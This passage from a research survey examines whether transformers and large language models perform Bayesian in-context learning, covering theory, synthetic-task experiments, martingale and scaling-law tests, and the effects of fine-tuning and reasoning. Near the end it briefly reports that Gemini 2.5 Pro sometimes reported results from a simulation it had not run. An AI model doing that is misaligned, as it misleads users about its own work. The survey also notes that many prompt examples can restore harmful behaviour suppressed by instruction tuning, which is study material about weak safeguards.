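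Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, come closest to a deep transformer. They prove global convergence for softmax attention with any number of layers, all trained together on finite data. The excess risk falls exponentially with the number of training steps, down to a floor roughly inversely proportional to the number of training pairs, and the bound doesn't worsen with depth. But all the data come from one fixed linear map, so the network has no new task to learn from its prompt. The map must also meet a positivity condition, and training uses a purpose-built optimiser, Hera-PSD, which rescales each layer's weights.

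In a small forecasting problem, with the same number of steps for each optimiser, Hera-PSD had 88% lower test error than AdamW, and a simpler version without a convergence proof had 98% lower error. This is only one stylised experiment, but it suggests that a standard optimiser can produce a much less accurate model than the same architecture allows.

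## Do trained transformers behave like the algorithm the theory names?

Proofs that training succeeds cover only a few simple architectures. For other transformers, we can check by training one on synthetic tasks, where the target algorithm is easy to compute, and comparing its predictions with the algorithm's.

### Early matches with least squares

Garg and colleagues tested a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on noiseless linear tasks with 20-dimensional inputs. They scaled the squared error so that a model that always answers zero scores 1. Least squares recovers a task's weights exactly from 20 examples, whereas the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

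The model could not have reached this accuracy by reusing the weight vector of a similar training task, because even the best of the 32 million weight vectors from training would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new task. Another model, trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, did almost as well, although the best of those would leave an error of about 0.5.

Prompts unlike those in pretraining are a better test of which algorithm the model resembles. When Garg and colleagues added noise to the answers, though pretraining had included none, the model's error peaked near 20 examples. Least squares has the same peak because it fits the noise exactly when there are as many examples as input dimensions. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty has no such peak. Unlike least squares, though, the transformer does not work for inputs of any size. When the inputs were three times as large as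 in pretraining, its error with 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Tripling the inputs also triples the answers, but that alone would raise the error to only about 0.005.

They also trained models on other kinds of task. When only three of the 20 inputs mattered, the transformer's error with ten examples was 0.09, against 0.08 for the Lasso. On random decision trees with 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, against 0.31 for the best standard method they tried. The comparison doesn't include the Bayes predictor for random trees, which is the natural target here, so we can't tell how much of the 0.12 is pretraining error.

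Akyürek and colleagues looked more closely at prompts with eight input variables and fewer than eight examples. Infinitely many weight vectors fit such data perfectly, and different algorithms give different ones. The usual form of least squares gives the shortest. Their 16-layer transformer's predictions nearly matched those of least squares, with a mean squared difference below 0.01 at almost every prompt length. Predictions from nearest-neighbour averages and a single gradient step were much further from the transformer's.

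They then added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and drew the task weights with variance $\tau^2$. Ridge regression is the Bayes predictor if its penalty is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This penalty matched the transformer best for every combination of $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ they tried. The result without noise is a limiting case, because ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm exact fit as the penalty goes to zero.

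Smaller networks resembled other algorithms. On noiseless tasks, a one-layer model was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. The two- to four-layer models may have had too few layers to finish an iterative method, since gradient descent that stops early shrinks its estimate much as ridge regression does.

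### Two priors that fit the same pretraining data

In most of these experiments, every sequence had a new task. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew $J$ weight vectors from a normal distribution and reused them throughout pretraining. Strictly, $\pi$ is then the uniform distribution on those $J$ vectors, and the Bayes predictor is a weighted average of them. But someone who knew that the vectors came from a normal distribution might prefer ridge regression, the Bayes predictor for that distribution.

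These predictors can give very different predictions. Suppose the model has one weight $w$, the noise has variance 0.25, and four observations at $x=1$ have a mean of 0.3. If the list contains only $w=-1$ and $w=+1$, the observations favour $+1$ by odds of about 15,000 to 1, so the finite-list predictor gives 0.9999. The predictor with a standard normal prior gives $\tfrac{16}{17}\times0.3 = 0.28$. The table lists each predictor's prediction for this example and its mean squared error about the true $w$ after four observations.

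| Prior | Prediction | Error on the two listed tasks | Error on new tasks from the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = -1$ or $+1$ | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.41 |
| Standard normal | 0.28 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

Pretraining on the list favors the first predictor, because its error on the listed tasks is hundreds of times smaller than the second's. On new tasks, its error is about seven times larger than the second's.

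### The task-diversity threshold

In their main experiment, Raventós and colleagues used eight-dimensional inputs, up to 16 examples per prompt and noise of variance 0.25. They trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in total. They drew new inputs and noise for every sequence, so only the regression weight vectors repeated.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely followed the finite-list predictor, so it was nearly optimal on the listed tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks $J$ grew, the transformer's predictions moved towards ridge regression much faster than the finite-list predictor's did. With 32,768 tasks, the transformer matched ridge regression on new tasks, while the finite-list predictor still did much worse.

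Raventós and colleagues tested whether this was a sign of unfinished training by doubling and quadrupling the number of sequences per step. If it was, the extra sequences per task should have moved the model towards the finite-list predictor, which has the lowest possible pretraining loss. The model did move away from ridge regression for lists of between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, but it moved closer to ridge regression at 32,768 tasks and above. When they doubled the number of training steps, the threshold stayed between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks.

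Above the threshold, the model departs from the predictor that minimises its pretraining loss, and does better on new tasks as a result. The risk identity still holds, and the model has a positive Bayes gap relative to the list, but closing that gap would make the model worse on new tasks.

This complicates the theorems about the empirical risk minimiser. If the transformer class contains the finite-list predictor, with enough sequences per task the minimiser is that predictor or very close to it. A guarantee for the minimiser on new tasks can then be no better than the finite-list predictor's performance on them. The trained model does better because it is not the minimiser, just as Lu and colleagues' linear layer improved when a penalty kept it from fitting its training data exactly.

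The results don't fit two simple explanations of how the transformer handles new tasks: that it remembers the listed tasks imprecisely, or that those tasks cover the space of possible tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested the first by replacing each listed task with a small normal distribution around it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat this smoothed predictor. The number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the threshold grew only in proportion to the number of inputs, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks with eight inputs to $2^{15}$ with 16 and $2^{16}$ with 32.

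The threshold depends on the network's size and training. A four-layer model had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and making that model deeper or wider raised it. Widening the eight-layer model made no difference. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training has a similar built-in bias even without weight decay.

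### Memorising and generalising predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to predict when a transformer will behave like each predictor. They call the finite-list predictor "memorising" and the one for the underlying distribution "generalising". They study linear regression, a classification problem and an urn problem, in which the model is given a sequence of coloured balls and predicts the next colour. In all three, the transformer's outputs are usually close to those of one predictor and sometimes lie between the two.

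Their formula treats pretraining itself as a Bayesian choice between the two. After $s$ training steps, the model's output is a weighted average of the two predictions, and the weights satisfy

$$\log\frac{\text{weight on memorising}}{\text{weight on generalising}} = \gamma\, s^{1-a}\,\Delta L - \Delta C .$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is than ridge regression's on the pretraining tasks, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex the memorising predictor is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and raising the compressed size to a power $\beta$. The memorising predictor's complexity grows with $J$ because it has to store the pretraining tasks, while the code for ridge regression stays the same. Wurgaft and colleagues fit only $\gamma$, $a$ and $\beta$ to the transformer's outputs.

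Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. If the memorising predictor has a lower loss, the first term eventually overtakes it. The weights are equal at

$$s^* = \Big(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\Big)^{1/(1-a)} .$$

With $a = 1/2$, doubling the extra complexity makes the changeover take four times as long to arrive. A longer list also brings the two predictors closer together, which reduces $\Delta L$ and delays the changeover further. The changeover can come too late for any practical training run to reach.

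The formula reproduced the transformers' outputs with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 in linear regression, where 1 is a perfect fit, and did about as well on the other two problems. It also captured the effect of network size. Transformers with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, and their fitted complexity penalty was smaller.

On this account, the task-diversity threshold depends on how long training lasts. In the urn problem, Wurgaft and colleagues found that even models trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising, and they dispute the claim that such models only move closer to the generalising predictor. Raventós and colleagues had checked their four-layer model over two million steps, about a billion sequences, and saw no such drift above the threshold. These observations could both be correct, because a model that shows no drift in a finite run might still drift in a much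 longer one. It seems risky, though, to treat 32,768 tasks as a fixed requirement.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Ridge regression is optimal for the distribution the listed tasks were drawn from, and choosing it can be optimal for a learner that penalises complexity. This account helps reconcile the results, but it leaves much freedom to choose the prior after seeing the outputs. Its predictions about training time are stronger evidence for it than the fact that the outputs can be called Bayesian. The fits also concern prompts from the listed tasks, so they don't directly test the formula on new tasks.

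Other experiments show more than competition between two predictors. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a task that a model can solve either from the prompt or from information stored in its weights. In-context learning appears and then fades, and a hybrid of the two strategies replaces it. The strategies can also help each other develop, so a strategy that later fades may appear only because the other was forming.

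Transformers can also memorise before they generalise. In *A Bayesian perspective on the role of epistemic uncertainty for delayed generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained transformers to infer a hidden linear rule in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. After long training, the models went suddenly from memorising to generalising, a pattern known as grokking. Epistemic uncertainty, which here means uncertainty about the network's weights after training and not about the task in the prompt, fell sharply at the same time. It can be measured without correct answers, so it might show when a model has begun to generalise.

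When $\Delta L$ is positive, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can't produce this order, because more training only adds weight to the memorising predictor. Either the generalising rule also fits the training data better in this case, or the rule takes time to form and the formula leaves that out.

### Measuring the Bayes gap

When every task is new, there is only one Bayes predictor to compare with. Wakayama and Suzuki measured the Bayes gap for GPT-2-style transformers trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions, using 1,000 fresh prompts for each measurement. They varied the number of pretraining sequences $M$ for prompts of 5, 10 and 15 examples and, separately, the context length $n$ for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pretraining sequences. The gap generally fell as $M$ or $n$ grew.

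They then pooled the measurements and fitted three formulas.

| Formula for the Bayes gap | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $a + b(nM)^{-\beta} + c/M$ | 0.91 |
| $a + bM^{-\beta}$ | 0.03 |
| $a + cn^{-\gamma}$ | 0.02 |

The joint formula has the same form as the theoretical bound, plus a constant. It fits far better than the others, so a theory that includes only one of the two quantities leaves most of the variation in these data unexplained.

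The comparison doesn't show that $n$ and $M$ must enter as a product. A formula that depends on only one of them gives the same value to all runs that differ only in the other, so it will fit pooled data badly. A formula that adds separate terms for $n$ and $M$ would be a stronger test. The joint formula also has one more fitted constant than either alternative in the table. Wakayama and Suzuki read the result as support for the general form of the bound, not for its exponents or constants.

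### Comparing losses on the same sequences

A low average loss can hide the differences that matter, as the earlier example with long prompts showed. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke warn against inferring Bayesian behaviour from such a loss and make a more detailed comparison. They trained transformers with up to 26 million weights to predict the next symbol in random sequences. They then ran the transformer and the exact Bayes predictor on the same beginnings of the same test sequences and subtracted one log loss from the other. A hard sequence raises both losses, so the difference is much less noisy than either loss alone.

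In the simplest test, one transformer was trained on tosses of coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on tosses of coins with every bias equally likely. On new coins of the first kind, the first transformer's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The gap between the exact Bayes predictors for the same two priors was almost the same, at 2.290 bits, so the transformers had learned to use the prior from their training data as well as to count heads.

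A harder case has 16 symbols, each of which stands for a pair of hidden values. The two values evolve independently, but the code that maps pairs to symbols changes from sequence to sequence. Excess loss is measured here against a predictor that knows the code and the transition probabilities. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayes predictor has an excess loss of 0.038 bits per symbol. Two-layer transformers had 0.134 to 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.124 of a Bayes predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training came down to 0.040. So the two-layer models' loss was close to that of a Bayesian learner with the wrong prior, and their learning curves alone would not have shown that the prior was wrong.

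Feder and Urbanke also calculated how the Bayes predictor would respond to new situations and checked whether the transformer did the same. In one test, the symbols again stand for pairs of independent values, now with a fixed code available to both predictors. The test sequences use a scrambled version of the code, which makes the values dependent. The Bayes predictor still treats them as independent, so part of its loss remains however long the sequence gets. In another test, the rules that govern one or both values change partway through the sequence. Because the Bayes predictor treats the values separately, two changes should add exactly twice as much loss as one.

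A third test concerns copying, which means predicting that a repeated symbol will be followed by whatever followed it last time. This may help, but only if the order of symbols carries information. Feder and Urbanke measured how much a transformer gained from order by comparing it with one trained on shuffled sequences. The corresponding comparison for the Bayes predictor is with a version that uses only symbol frequencies.

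| Test | Predicted from Bayes (bits) | Transformer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled code: extra loss after 1,024 symbols | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Two changed rules: added loss after 1,024 symbols | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Value of symbol order after 64 symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The fourth test measured predictions made right after a symbol's first appearance, when the sequence contains no examples of what follows it. If the same successors are common after every symbol, the Bayes predictor can learn this from the other symbols. The eight-layer transformers stayed within 0.015 bits of the Bayes predictor. Where there was no such pattern, the transformers correctly made nearly uniform predictions.

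These tests are much harder to pass by accident than a comparison of average loss. The scrambled-code test is perhaps the most interesting, because its sequences lie outside the pretraining family and the transformer still made the same mistake as the Bayes predictor. Goddard and colleagues' transformers, by contrast, avoided the Bayes predictor's mistakes when their pretraining tasks were varied enough. So a model that agrees with the Bayes predictor on the pretraining distribution may not agree with it elsewhere. The doubling test is less specific than the others, because any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would pass it.

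### What matching outputs leave open

Matching the algorithm's outputs is enough for guarantees about a transformer's average loss on tasks from $\pi$. The transformer's internal computation matters when we want to know where its outputs will stop matching the algorithm's.

Exact least squares and a few steps of gradient descent can agree on well-conditioned prompts and differ on others. In one test, Garg and colleagues drew 20-dimensional inputs whose variance fell like $1/i^2$ across directions, from 1 down to 1/400. Their transformer had 12 layers, and 12 plain gradient steps would leave about 97% of the error along the weakest direction. The transformer matched least squares up to ten examples, but then its error levelled off. An iterative method that ran out of layers would level off like this, but so might a network that does something else and never trained on such inputs.

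Akyürek and colleagues trained small separate networks, called probes, to recover two quantities from a transformer's activations on a problem with four inputs. The quantities were $\mathbf X^\top\mathbf y$, which is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its answer, and the least-squares weight vector. The probes could recover $\mathbf X^\top\mathbf y$ from about layer 7 and the weight vector from about layer 12, the order expected of a method that computes the sum first and then solves for the weights. As a control, they probed a transformer whose tasks all had the same weight vector, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Those probes were much worse at recovering $\mathbf X^\top\mathbf y$.

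However, a probe can recover a quantity that the network never uses. A stronger test would change the activations so that the probe outputs a different weight vector, then check whether the predictions change to match. The probes also had to be nonlinear to work well, whereas the hand-built constructions store these quantities directly. With inputs of dimension $d = 8$, trained models came close to ridge regression using rows of 16 entries, while the construction based on the Sherman–Morrison formula needs about $d^2 = 64$. At least at that size, the network must be using a method that needs fewer entries.

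The same caution applies to the word "Bayesian". Feder and Urbanke point out that agreement in loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior. They hypothesize that attention collects the relevant counts and the feed-forward layers convert them into a forecast. With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the posterior predictive probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). A network that counts heads and applies this formula gives the Bayesian answer to every prompt without representing a distribution over the coin's bias.

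## Which assumptions carry over to large language models?

In most experiments, researchers have chosen $\pi$, so they could compare a trained model with the Bayes predictor. But a large language model learns from documents that nobody generated from a list of tasks. The table shows why the bounds need each assumption and how well it holds for three kinds of model. The tabular models are prior-data fitted networks such as TabPFN.

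| Assumption | What fails without it | Small models on synthetic tasks | Tabular models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks from a fixed $\pi$ | $M$ sequences contain less information than the bounds assume | Holds if every sequence has a new task | Holds for the simulator | Fails, since documents copy each other |
| Exchangeable examples within a task | The best prediction can depend on their order | Usually holds by design | Plausible for independent rows, not for time series | Holds for some prompts, not for documents |
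| Bounded inputs and outputs | A few extreme sequences can dominate the loss | Holds, or nearly holds for Gaussian data | Rescaling helps, but outliers remain | Finite vocabulary, but unbounded log loss |
| Realizability | Some error remains however large $M$ is | Proved for several target algorithms | Unknown for a realistic simulator | Unknown |
| Limited model class | The estimation error has no useful bound | Holds, with very large constants | Holds, with very large constants | Holds formally, but the class is enormous |
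| Near-minimal training loss | The trained model can differ from the minimiser | Testable if the Bayes predictor is known | Hard to test | Hard to test, and later training changes the objective |
| Test tasks covered by $\pi$ | Even the Bayes predictor can be wrong | The researcher decides | Depends on the simulator | Unknown |

Dependent documents and unbounded noise are fairly minor problems. As with repeated tasks, we can count each group of copied documents as one document, and noise with thin tails usually adds only logarithmic factors.

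Exchangeability depends partly on the architecture. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) attributes the order sensitivity of GPT-style transformers to positional encoding, which marks each token's position, and the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones.

The size of the model class is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each and trains on 15 billion independent documents. Then $\log\mathcal N/M$ is about 5.9 nats before any constants, while guessing uniformly from 100,000 tokens gives a loss of only 11.5 nats per token. Such a bound barely constrains a real model's error. The theory is more useful as an idealisation with testable qualitative predictions, for example that a rare task needs more examples and that the order of interchangeable examples doesn't matter.

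### Why nobody can write down π

Text doesn't come divided into tasks. Suppose a corpus mixes two kinds of document in equal proportion, each produced by its own hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a word from each. We could describe this corpus as two tasks with probability one half each, or as a single task whose larger hidden Markov model also records the kind of document in its hidden state. Both descriptions give every document the same probability, so we can't determine from any amount of text which task distribution $\pi$ is right.

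Picking one description would not be enough either. To calculate the Bayes predictor for a prompt, we need to know how often each continuation would follow it, but most long prompts, probably including the one about chess openings and landmarks, don't appear in any document. The predictor then depends on how we generalise from the documents we have, which $\pi$ was supposed to specify.

Without $\pi$, we can't calculate a task's prior probability, the size of a shift or the model's Bayes gap. The claim that a language model is Bayesian also becomes hard to refute, because some prior would explain almost any set of answers. Researchers therefore either assume a particular structure for text or test properties that all priors of a certain kind share.

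### Documents as a mixture of hidden Markov models

Xie and colleagues assume that each document has a latent concept $\theta$, drawn from a prior, and that $\theta$ sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. In a biography, for instance, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far.

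A prompt might pair Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then ask about Marie Curie. As with the earlier task families, if each example on average provides evidence against a wrong concept, that concept's posterior weight falls exponentially relative to the weight of the true concept $\theta^\star$, and the model in effect selects $\theta^\star$.

The difficulty is that prompts don't look like natural documents. Biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Such a jump is improbable under every concept, but it may be less improbable under a wrong one. The separation condition requires each example to carry enough information to outweigh this:

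$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^\star\|\theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}} .$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in an example, and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average evidence that the $j$-th token provides against $\theta$. The term $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is $\log(1/c)$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the starting probability of every hidden state. The term $\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$ is an upper bound on how much the separator between examples, such as a line break, can favour a wrong concept.

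Suppose $c$ is 0.01, and the upper and lower bounds on each probability involving separators differ by a factor of two. Then the right-hand side is $\log 100 + 3\log 2 \approx 6.7$ nats. If each token provides 0.5 nats of evidence, the examples need at least 14 tokens.

When the condition holds for every wrong concept, the model's most likely answer becomes the correct one as $n$ grows. Concepts that don't meet it predict similarly to $\theta^\star$, and under a smoothness condition they add an error of at most order $1/k$. The examples may also start somewhat unusually. If the best answer has probability 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, the distribution of an example's first hidden state must be within 0.125, in total variation, of the distribution after a separator in a real document.

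This guarantee is narrower than the earlier ones because it covers only the most likely answer. The model's probabilities could still be far off. Each unnatural jump can also add to the log loss, so the total excess may grow with the number of examples instead of staying below $\log(1/p)$. The theorem assumes the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound of Zhang and colleagues allows for pretraining error.

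The assumptions about text are strong too. Under the true concept, any hidden state must be able to lead to any other in one step, which rules out hidden states that store the previous few words. According to *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), later work simplifies the model by using topics as concepts. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the theorem of Xie and colleagues does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

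Xie and colleagues tested their theory on a synthetic corpus of 1,000 documents from five hidden Markov models. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept or when the prompts used new concepts. Reordering four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40%. This may still be consistent with Bayesian inference, because order carries information under a hidden Markov model.

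A comparison of architectures raises a bigger problem for arguments based on pretraining error. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM (an older type of network) had a slightly worse validation loss than a 16-layer transformer, 1.35 against 1.33, but it answered 96% of the longest prompts correctly, compared with 85% for the transformer. Prompts are so unlike the training documents that a model's answers to them hardly affect its average loss.

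### Does imagining more data change the prediction?

Other tests don't require choosing a prior. One property they can check is the martingale property: if examples are exchangeable, a Bayesian learner's prediction shouldn't change, on average, when it first samples more examples from its own predictions. For the coin with a uniform prior, the Bayes predictor gives heads a probability of 4/5 after three heads. If it samples one more toss, it predicts 5/6 after a head and 4/6 after a tail, and the average is still $\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac56 + \tfrac15\cdot\tfrac46 = \tfrac45$. A learner that moved to 0.9 after a head and 0.7 after a tail would average 0.86, so it would become more confident in heads, on average, from data it had generated itself.

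In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this property on models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. They gave a model some examples, let it continue the sequence many times, and compared the results with those of a reference Bayesian model. After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when the continuations were 25 tosses long, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when the continuations were 100 tosses long. With normally distributed numbers, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a text version about symptoms and disease.

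They also checked whether uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate as examples accumulate. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few examples. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Failures over long continuations are hard to interpret because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. A model that departs from the task with probability 1% at each step does so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues therefore focused on short continuations and removed outliers.

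They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The evidence seems to support a narrower claim, that the models don't treat these examples as exchangeable. The Bayes predictor for real text might not either, since lists of numbers in documents often have trends or patterns. The failures are still a good reason not to use such a model where order is known to be irrelevant, for example to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial. Passing the martingale test wouldn't prove much, because a model that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes it without learning anything.

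In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary use of language models by asking Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. In their Llama example, the average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Predictions that settle can still be inaccurate. On a commonsense benchmark, Llama's repeated answers were 50% accurate, compared with 78% when it was asked directly. Starting the sequence with five independent answers from the same model reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

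### What order sensitivity costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail such tests and ask how much worse their predictions are as a result. Let $b$ be the Bayes predictor's distribution, which is the same for every order of the examples. Let $q_g$ be the model's distribution when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average over orders. Then

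$$\mathbb E_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J = \sum_y b(y)\big\{\log\bar q(y) - \mathbb E_g\log q_g(y)\big\} .$$

The extra loss from order sensitivity, $J$, is never negative because the logarithm is concave. Suppose the Bayes predictor gives heads a probability of 0.8, and the model gives 0.7 for one order and 0.9 for the other. The model's average prediction is 0.8, so the first term is zero, but using a single order adds 0.035 nats of loss on average.

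Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into each model's predictions to prevent infinite losses. After 256 random zeros and ones, the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the Bayes predictor's by 0.020 bits per prediction, and that of the 14B version by 0.011. These gaps are large compared with the roughly 0.003 bits that the Bayes predictor itself loses at this length by not knowing the coin's bias. Averaging the predictions over different orders of the same zeros and ones reduced the gaps to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits, so order sensitivity probably accounts for most of the excess.

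On long sequences, a Bayesian learner is hard to distinguish from one that reports raw frequencies. But after four examples, the averaged predictions were 0.13 to 0.15 bits closer to the Bayes predictor than to the raw frequencies. They were nearly as close to add-one smoothing, which is the Bayes predictor for a uniform prior.

Chlon and colleagues also intervened on the activations, which probing alone doesn't do. They copied a small part of Qwen2.5-7B's activations from one prompt into another that had different counts of zeros and ones. The predictions for the second prompt moved 85 to 88% of the way towards those for the first, while copying random parts had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the counts.

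Order sensitivity hurts predictions more on some tasks than on others. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's log loss by only 0.002 nats. On questions with unordered pieces of evidence, averaging lowered the loss by 0.10 nats per token for Qwen and 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Removing the sensitivity to order can also make predictions worse. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position markers at each example, predictions on a Bayesian task varied 21 times less with order, but the log loss rose by 0.02 nats. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) instead encourages order-independent generation and filters out non-Bayesian continuations. *Position* (2026) describes prompts that reduce the violations and a training method, Bayesian teaching, that makes belief updates more coherent.

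### Bayesian scaling laws

A Bayesian learner should also improve with more examples in a predictable way. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for this. In the simplest case, the model chooses between the right task, with prior probability $\rho$, and one alternative. These tasks give each correct example probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$. After $n$ examples, the model gives the next one the probability

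$$\frac{\rho P_+^{Kn+1} + (1-\rho)P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho P_+^{Kn} + (1-\rho)P_-^{Kn}} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of updates that each example is worth. With $\rho = 0.01$, $P_+ = 0.8$, $P_- = 0.2$ and $K = 1$, the probability is 0.21 with no examples, 0.44 after three and 0.75 after five.

On models trained from scratch on synthetic documents like those of Xie and colleagues, the formula extrapolated well. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with a typical error of 4.9% of the mean, compared with 6.2% for a power law. The fitted priors were also roughly uniform, matching how the researchers had generated the data.

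On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the formula's average error was 16.3%, while three non-Bayesian formulas had errors between 16.0% and 16.8%. The learning curves are therefore compatible with Bayesian learning but don't distinguish it from the alternatives, and Arora and colleagues don't claim that they do. The coefficient $K$ can also hide departures from Bayes' rule, because a learner that counted every example twice would fit equally well with a doubled $K$.

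### What further training does to the posterior

Developers usually train a language model further on instructions and rewards before releasing it. This training does not aim for low loss on the pretraining documents, so the argument that the model approximates the pretraining posterior no longer applies directly.

Fine-tuning on chosen answers still minimises log loss, but on different data. If the new data changes only how common each task is, the result is a Bayesian learner with a new prior. Arora and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had a lower fitted prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought it back.

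Under the formula, a lower prior gives limited protection. With the values above, each example multiplies the odds of the suppressed task by four, so making its prior odds ten thousand times smaller delays its return by fewer than seven examples.

Further training with DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, had a different effect on Arora and colleagues' small synthetic models. It changed the models' predictions within each task as well as the priors, and all the scaling laws fitted worse with more DPO.

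Reward training moves the target away from the posterior predictive. Fan considers the common objective that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. If the reference model gives answer $y$ probability $q_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and the answer earns reward $r(y)$, the model that maximises this objective gives $y$ a probability proportional to $q_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. This has the form of Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior, but the reward needn't be a log-likelihood.

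Suppose the reference model correctly gives heads a probability of 0.8. If each correct guess earns one point, the expected rewards for guessing heads and tails are 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.2$, the trained model guesses heads 98.8% of the time. This is sensible for earning points, but the posterior probability of heads is still 0.8, so a model that samples actions this way is no longer doing Thompson sampling.

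Further training may explain some of the test results. Falck and colleagues suggest it as one reason GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coin tosses. In a test in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief received 25 supporting and 25 contradictory facts. Its belief fell to 0.51, whereas an explicit Bayesian update gave 0.74. The paper names instruction tuning as a likely cause. Both explanations are plausible but remain conjectures.

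Tests on models without this further training avoid the problem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared such models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones updated their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' rule.

### Models that reason before they answer

Better inference doesn't always lead to better predictions. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities, and their updates occasionally matched the exact posterior. But they didn't reliably use what they had inferred to predict outcomes.

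Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, examined what reasoning and code add. The models had to identify one of eight fictional protein classes from up to six experiments. The prompt stated the prior and the probabilities of the measurements, so the researchers could calculate the correct posterior. Without reasoning, all five open models they tested ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent did.

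With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but sometimes reported results from one it had not run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent. The failures without reasoning may not apply to the stronger models available by late 2026.

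This differs from the Bayesian inference in the theorems, which concern a single prediction under a prior learned in pretraining. Here the prompt supplies the prior, and the model works through the calculation step by step. A model that does this well may not do the kind of inference in the theorems well. When Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities of related events in separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model can apply the rules of probability to numbers in its prompt, but its answers in separate conversations don't behave as if they come from one fixed posterior.
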